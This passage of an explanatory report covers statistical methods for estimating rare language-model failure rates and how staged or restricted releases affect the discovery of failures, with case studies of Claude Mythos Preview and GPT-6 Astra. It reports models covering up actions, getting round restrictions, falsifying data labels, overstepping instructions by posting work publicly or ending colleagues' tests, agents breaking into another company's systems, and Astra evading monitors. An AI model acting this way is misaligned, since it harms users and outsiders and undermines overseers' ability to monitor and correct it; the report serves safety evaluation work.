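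Parulekar and Liu checked the estimates against counts from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so its count is uncertain by about half. The stepwise method's errors were much larger. Their standard deviation ranged across targets from 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or from a factor of five to more than 1,000. Most of the error came from a poor mathematical description of the model's activations, so repeated runs for the same target gave very similar answers, which could all be wrong.

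The models also had only one to four layers, and the inputs were tokens drawn independently rather than text a person would write. The method may count activations that no actual text could produce.

In September, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated similar rates for a fixed input and a randomly chosen answer. In most of their tests, they estimated how often a particular token would appear in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens. Like Angell's team, they sample from an altered model, but they create it by further training. The training rewards the model for making the target token more likely at each step and penalises it for departing from the original model, with a stronger penalty when the weights become too uneven. It doesn't need an example of the rare event, which helps when none has been observed.

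Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which is roughly 20 times larger. For single tokens, they could check rates of one in a billion without generating billions of answers, because the model assigns the target token a probability at every step, even when it doesn't write that token. Adding up the chance that the token first appears at each step gives a precise rate from ordinary passages. For the rarest token events, these reference rates had a standard error of about 1%.

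After training, the method estimated each rate from only 128 passages. For 60 events on GPT-2 Small with rates between one in ten million and one in a billion, 95% of estimates fell within a margin of error that averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. This is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that would occur a few times a day at ChatGPT's scale from one that would occur thousands of times a day.

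Training uses 38,400 passages for each event, so the method uses less computing than ordinary sampling only when the event is rare enough. For three common words in a set order, which appeared in about one passage in 10,000, the method used more than twice as much computing as ordinary sampling. For another sequence, which appeared about once in 800,000 passages, it used 35 times less. The reduction was smaller when three words could appear in any order, because the altered model then had to produce all the orders.

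### Reversing the effect of safety training

Developers often want to know whether a round of safety training has made a failure rarer, but they may be unable to tell from ordinary tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) mentions a study that found no case of a certain kind of cheating in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 930.

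Reichherzer and colleagues use the fact that the developer has the model from both before and after safety training. This training shifts the probability of each token. Their method measures the shift and applies it in reverse, past the original model, until failures become common. They tested it on versions of an open model, Qwen3-8B, that they had trained to write more secure code. In the main example, the model had to write a comparison of two secret codes whose running time revealed nothing about them. It failed if it wrote a plain comparison instead.

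On a scale of reversal, the trained model is at −1 and the original model is at 0. At 4.5 on this scale, 124 of 1,024 answers were failures, or 12%. The probabilities of the tokens in those failures show how quickly the failure rate changes at that point. The method assumes that the logarithm of the rate changes at that speed all the way back to the trained model, 5.5 units away. If, for example, the rate fell fivefold with each unit, the trained model would fail about once in 58,000 answers. If it fell only fourfold, the estimate would be one in 17,000, so a modest error in the slope can change the estimate more than threefold.

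A second, unlabelled set of answers helps to choose where to measure. The choice depends on how far the altered model has moved from the original, and the method is designed to stop before failures become so common that the line bends. A program then has to judge only about 1,000 answers.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of answers. Of the estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, for rates down to about one in 100,000. They also applied importance sampling to the same answers. Both methods did well for short pieces of code with only one way to fail. The table shows five of the 12 results for longer functions. A value of 1 means that the estimate equals the count.

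| Failure rate by direct count | Extrapolation, relative to count | Importance sampling, relative to count | Share of actual failures that the altered model reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,300 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 1 in 12,500 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 1 in 260 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 1 in 11,000 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |

In the first row, the altered model failed in ways that the trained model did not, and importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low. In the second row, the rate was too high because one rare failure received an enormous weight. The example with answers A and B showed both errors. Extrapolation was more accurate when the altered model reproduced few of the actual failures, though it was still eight times too low in one case. A developer can't know the values in the last column in advance, because calculating them requires the large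 direct count that the method is meant to avoid.

Some of the counts are also small, such as the five failures in the second row. A disagreement between the two methods may still be a useful warning, and checking for one requires no further answers.

### What these estimates can replace

To use any of these methods, someone must name the failure, have a way to recognise it, and have either a sample of suitable inputs or a description of how to generate them. The methods are therefore most useful for faults like the vending machine's, where the input is ordinary and the failure is rare. A developer who suspects that a model sometimes deletes the wrong folder could collect requests to tidy up files and use them to estimate how often this happens, without waiting for customers to lose data.

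For GPT-5.6, such an estimate would have been useful only if OpenAI had tested the model outside a sandbox on tasks involving temporary folders. If it had tested only sandboxed sessions, it could have correctly measured a very low rate and still been surprised by failures in public use.

Finding a good method for making the failure more common is also hard when it can happen in several ways. Yang and colleagues discuss training an altered model to issue delete commands more often, as a step towards studying destructive deletions. If this also produces many harmless deletions, the developer only wastes some samples. But if the training encourages only one command and the model can delete files with another, the estimate may miss much of the risk.

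Importance sampling also becomes harder as tasks get longer. If the altered model makes each token of a 1,000-token answer just 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times more likely, and its weight shrinks by the same factor. Small differences between answers can therefore produce huge differences between their weights. Yang and colleagues tested answers of up to 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues studied single replies from models that don't reason before answering. A programming agent may write many thousands of tokens in one session, and its next step also depends on the results of its commands.

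Importance sampling also doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. It estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, so when a failure is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases, just as they do in a direct count. The October tests avoided most of this problem by using programs to check code, but no such programs exist for flattery or bad advice to someone in distress.

The most impressive checks also involved events unlike real failures. A token's one-in-a-billion rate is easy to verify because the model computes the token's probability at every step. Nobody has a comparable formula for the probability that a model will encourage a delusion or delete the wrong folder. A developer could estimate before release that such a failure happens once in a billion uses, but would need billions of uses to check the estimate.

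Even an uncertain estimate can help a developer decide whether to release a model. Suppose that one message in 10,000 asks for a certain kind of help, and that the model fails on one in a million of those requests. The overall rate is one failure in ten billion messages, or one every four days at ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true rate could be anywhere from one failure every 40 days to two or three a day. A company might accept any rate in that range if the failure is a rude answer, but none of them if it is instructions that could kill many people.

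People outside the company have fewer options. Importance sampling and ALE need detailed probabilities from the model, and Angell's method also needs access to its internal workings. Independent researchers can use these methods on open models, but for a closed model they generally need the developer's cooperation. Anyone who can query a model repeatedly can use extrapolation, but it costs much more per input.

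These methods could also use stored conversations, as Deployment Simulation does, instead of invented inputs. The conversations would supply the variety of real requests, and the estimates would reveal failures too rare to appear when each conversation is replayed once. But at 500 answers per conversation, a sample of 200,000 conversations would take 100 million answers for each kind of failure. The developer would have to choose which conversations to examine closely, and would probably choose those that already look risky, which may not include the pharmacist's prescription in Burmese.

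Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in actual traffic and estimate how much longer the model can stay in use before a serious failure becomes likely. During a staged release, this could give the developer a warning before the failure occurs, and users would keep adding inputs that the test set lacked. The forecasts would still cover only the failures the developer had chosen to measure.

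## What is lost, and what is spared, when fewer people use a model

Developers can estimate how often a failure occurs once they have thought of it, but they learn about other failures only when somebody runs into them. By choosing who can use a model, developers also choose who might find these failures. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both limited who could use some of their strongest models, and both described what the smaller groups found.

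### Four groups of users

A developer can open a model to the public, to a random 1% of the public, to selected organisations, or only to its own staff and their AI agents. The table compares these groups, using ChatGPT's traffic from June 2025 for the first two. Contracts and companies differ, so the last two rows describe typical arrangements.

| Users | Messages per day | Variety of use | Motive to probe | Free to report in public | Logging |
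|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 2.6 billion | Widest | Curiosity, research, gain | Yes | Partial |
| Random 1% of the public | 26 million | Almost as wide | The same | Yes | Partial |
| Selected organisations | Rarely published | Depends on who is chosen | Strong for testers, weak for others | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Staff and their agents | Possibly hundreds of millions | Narrow | Part of some people's jobs | Usually not | Nearly complete |

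Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks in conversations on Claude.ai, its public chat service, and the ten most common made up only 24% of the sample. Anthropic also found that coding makes up over half of Claude's use in India, compared with about a third worldwide, and that use is more varied in countries where more people have adopted Claude. This suggests that the first people to try a model are a narrower group than those who come later.

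A random 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is 12 million people. If one user in 10,000 works in a certain context, this sample includes about 1,200 of them. It misses only very rare contexts. If just 100 users share a context, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of them.

Selected organisations may have little reason to look for faults in a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company offered the model only to partners that maintain important software, under terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic also runs its bug bounty on its generally available models, so outside researchers have no comparable reward for probing this one.

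Other organisations get access because they are good at probing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a three-day test by Apollo Research, which had Astra do a simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data labels in 17 runs. With 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing this even once. A few skilled testers can replace many users if they have already thought of the situation to test.

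When the public uses a model, people can compare their complaints openly, as they did when GPT-5.6 deleted files. An outsider can also find a cause that the company missed, as Fitch did with Codex. If only staff and partners use a model, everyone else depends on the developer to disclose the model's failures. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview, the first model it wrote a system card for without making it generally available.

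Staff use has the best records. An OpenAI system monitors all work that Astra does with tools inside the company, including its written reasoning, and alerts people who can stop the work. By contrast, OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations covered only users who consented.

### The failures that remain

Suppose a small group uses a model exactly as the public would, but only a thousandth as much. If each tenfold range of failure rates contains ten failure modes, the group misses about 30 that the public would have found in the same time, because a thousandfold drop in use leaves three of those ranges unsearched.

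The residual failure rate, k/t, is then 1,000 times as high. It would be about one failure in 600,000 messages after a day with the small group, compared with about one in 600 million after a day of public use. If the developer then opened the model to everyone and fixed nothing for a day, these undiscovered modes would cause about 4,300 failures that day.

Waiting longer makes up little of the difference, because the small group would need 1,000 days to match one day of public use. In two months, about as long as OpenAI kept each model before replacing it, the group would match less than an hour and a half of public use.

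After the first day, however, a small group meets as many new failure modes per day as the public does. Between the ends of day 1 and day 10, each would find ten new ones, because each has increased its total use tenfold. The small group's discoveries are more common failures, and each of its messages is 1,000 times as likely to reveal a new failure mode as a message from the public at the same stage. Early users therefore take a greater personal risk than later ones. Everyone who doesn't have access yet benefits, because they avoid the failure while the developer works on a correction.

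### Many agents, few contexts

AI agents can replace much of the lost volume of use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

If a developer runs 30,000 agents continuously and each takes an action every ten seconds, they will take about 260 million actions a day, a tenth of the number of messages ChatGPT received daily in June 2025. Within 12 days, they would have a 95% chance of producing a failure that occurs once in a billion actions, if it can occur in the kind of work they do.

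OpenAI's research agents all work for one company. In January they mainly wrote code for research and its infrastructure, and by August they also gave much more technical help and monitored more experiments. Some take instructions from other agents, whose requests are presumably more alike than those of thousands of strangers.

Suppose internal use covers the contexts of 10% of the messages the public would send, each context has its own failure modes, and failures are equally common in every context. Even if staff found every failure in the contexts they cover, and the developer fixed them all, the public's failure rate would fall by only 10%. Running twice as many agents in the same contexts would not lower it further, just as extra messages from the 5,000 employees in the earlier example never raised their chance of finding a failure above 39%.

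The loss is smaller if a failure comes from a general habit of the model. A model that keeps going after being told to stop may do so for an accountant as well as for a programmer. Staff are also fairly good substitutes for the public when the product is a programming agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' tool use on Anthropic's public API. Staff are worse substitutes for the people who ask ChatGPT about a divorce or a sick goat.

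### The harm that a small release spares

A failure that happens once in ten million messages occurs 260 times a day with full public use. If the developer needs four days to correct it after the first case, another 1,040 cases will occur in the meantime.

If a random 1% of users got the model first, the same failure would happen 2.6 times a day. The developer would have a 95% chance of a first case within about 28 hours, and about ten more would follow during the four days. The staged release would spare users about 1,030 failures, but the other 99% would wait a few days longer for the model.

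This assumes that somebody recognises the first case. If people recognise only one case in 100, the developer learns of the failure after 100 cases on average, however many users there are. Those 100 cases take about nine hours with full public use and 38 days in the 1% release. A developer who widened access after a week of the 1% release would have had only a 17% chance of learning about the failure by then.

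We can work out how long the first stage has to be. Let s be the share of users in it, T its length in days, and D the number of days needed for a correction. By the rule of three, the stage has a 95% chance of including any failure that would happen at least 3/(sT) times a day after full release. If a failure at exactly this rate slipped through, the number of further cases before the correction would be about

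3D/(sT)

If correcting a failure takes four days, a single day at 1% of full use could miss a failure that then happens 1,200 times. Two weeks at 1% reduce that number to 86, and another week at 10% reduces it to 14. These figures do not depend on the total number of messages, which cancels out.

Staged release therefore works best for recognisable failures that take days to correct and do limited damage each time. If the developer could withdraw the model within 15 minutes of the first case, the one-in-ten-million failure would happen only about three more times even with full public use, so staging would prevent few failures. A failure that occurs once in ten billion messages is too rare for a small first stage to find reliably, since a 1% release would need more than three years for a 95% chance of showing it. But even at full scale it happens only about once every four days, so finding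 it early would also prevent few cases.

The calculation does not hold if a single case is intolerable. Suppose the one-in-ten-million failure is a working recipe for a poison gas. The 1% release has a 93% chance of producing it on the first day. Cutting use by another factor of 1,000 would still leave a 61% chance within a year. A smaller release only delays such a failure, so the developer has to prevent it by some other means.

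One of those means is to select users by who they are. If one person in a million would use a model to attack others, a random 1% of ChatGPT's users includes about 12 such people, but a short list of vetted organisations may include none. Selecting users this way protects against people with bad intentions, but much less against a model that takes a harmful action nobody asked for, since that can happen to even the most trustworthy user.

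### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because people might misuse its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it for defence. Anthropic notes that its safety policy did not require the restriction.

The most serious unrequested actions had already been discovered inside the company. For the first time, Anthropic had held a model back from general internal use for 24 hours while a small group tested it. The group ran about a dozen quick assessments, including a replay of a week of staff requests to coding agents. They found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and Anthropic opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026.

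A few dozen significant incidents followed in internal use. In one, an employee asked the model for a piece of technical work and it posted the work on a public website, which the employee had not wanted. In another, a researcher asked it to end one test running on a server, and it ended all similar tests, including colleagues' tests, despite warnings to be careful.

The 24-hour check had caught none of the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic says this was because its automated tester could not easily imitate very long sessions, many of the worst actions are so rare that finding them takes a large number of sessions, and the short deadline led the testers to concentrate on blatant failures. Anthropic also describes a tension between limiting a test to a few people and trying the model in as many settings as staff would later use. Limited variety was a problem even within one company, where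 the difference between the test group and the rest of the staff was enough to hide serious failures.

A longer check of the same kind might not have helped. Anthropic's main automated audit runs 2,300 sessions on each model, so it can reliably detect only failures that occur in at least about one in 770 sessions. The audit could not imitate long sessions on a networked computer well, so it would miss even a far more common failure that arose only in those sessions. Anthropic had seen loosely similar behaviour during training but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work.

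Internal use by staff and their agents revealed much rarer failures. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000. It found clear cases of earlier versions covering up what they had done in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Since it found some, it must have checked more than a million sessions. Large automated tests can find failures as rare as about one in 333,000, so internal use had revealed failures that would otherwise seem to need mass public use to find.

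Staff also gave the model harder work than most customers would. As Anthropic came to trust it, employees let it do more and supervised it less. The model therefore had more chances to make serious mistakes, which the company's monitors could record.

The same internal use is weaker evidence of what other people would encounter. Anthropic warns that cover-ups may be more common in settings where the model has more occasion to consider them. Most of the evidence also concerns earlier versions. Anthropic changed its training in response and found no clear cover-ups by the final version, but it does not say how many sessions with that version it checked. It published the system card only six weeks after internal use began, so users had less than six weeks to encounter a rare failure in the final version.

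A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents, but this is weak evidence of safety. If Anthropic's staff had 36 incidents and the partners used the model a hundredth as much, the partners would have about a 70% chance of having none, even at the same failure rate. The partners may also have lacked the automated monitoring that found many of the failures inside the company.

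The restricted release could also reveal little about how the model treats ordinary people. Anthropic put its tests of conversations about suicide, eating disorders and politics in an appendix because so few people would use the model for them. Flattery like GPT-4o's could do little harm among security engineers, but they would also be unlikely to discover it.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar experience a few months later with a model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped at a restriction and gone back to the user, but this one often kept trying, and OpenAI's tests before deployment had not covered some of its actions.

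OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole task, because a series of actions can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious cases over the next several weeks.

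These results are encouraging but limited. We should expect safeguards to do well on the failures that prompted them. OpenAI also does not say how many tasks the model completed in the weeks without a serious case, so we cannot tell how rare the remaining failures are.

OpenAI presents the episode as support for releasing models in steps and learning from their use, though the public had no part in it. A limited group of employees found failures that the tests had missed, and the company could respond before any customer encountered them. Staff are well placed to notice such failures because they often watch their agents closely. OpenAI found that in its research organisation, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

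Internal use can still harm outsiders. In one case, the long-running model had instructions to share its results only on the company's chat system, but published them on an open contest's website. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later records in the contest cite it. The contestants benefited from this disclosure, but if the model had published a customer's medical records, OpenAI could not have taken those back either.

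In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No customer had asked them to do anything. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable. The calculation for the 1% release assumes that harm rises with the number of users. This is reasonable for bad answers, each of which mostly affects one person, but a single agent with internet access can harm people who have never used the model.

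### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after these events, in stages that began inside the company. It required the model to pass alignment tests before any internal use, then restricted access for a period before letting staff use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would handle 54,218 tasks that staff had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts as serious misbehaviour, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

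The monitor flagged none of the tasks as part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, this shows only that it would flag fewer than one in 18,000 such tasks that way. OpenAI treats this result, like those from its earlier replays of staff sessions, mainly as a signal about risk inside the company.

The public stages of GPT-6 Astra's release began on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the first stage was meant to give businesses time to address vulnerabilities.

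Such a short stage can give defenders a head start, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose the first organisations produced 0.1% of ChatGPT's usual traffic for three days. Even if they had been a random sample of users, a failure at the detection floor could have gone unnoticed, then happened about 4,000 times in the four days it took to correct. They were not a random sample, so the stage reveals even less about failures that depend on a user's language or occupation.

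TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the model's staggered release frustrated users and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. Such complaints give a company a reason to shorten the first stage. But that stage has the fewest users, so it has to last the longest to reveal rare failures.

For Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, the stages are much longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a small group of testers would get them first, followed by a programme for defenders. Anthropic made a similar division after Mythos Preview. It says it released its next model of this kind in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and goes only to a few trusted partners.

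Under this arrangement, public users can find failures in everyday use and in the safeguards, such as the interruptions to legitimate work that OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause. Their use cannot reveal much about how the model behaves with the blocked functions turned on. The company has to learn that from its testers, partners and staff, who are few and mostly do similar work.

OpenAI has also narrowed the gap in logging between staff and the public by extending its internal monitoring to all outside use in which Astra works with tools, though this takes significant computing power. The change could combine the variety of public use with something like the records of internal use, and a monitor might detect an unwanted action that the customer never sees. But Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, and in OpenAI's tests it could sometimes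 evade the monitors when told to try. OpenAI warns that if this trend continues in later models, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.
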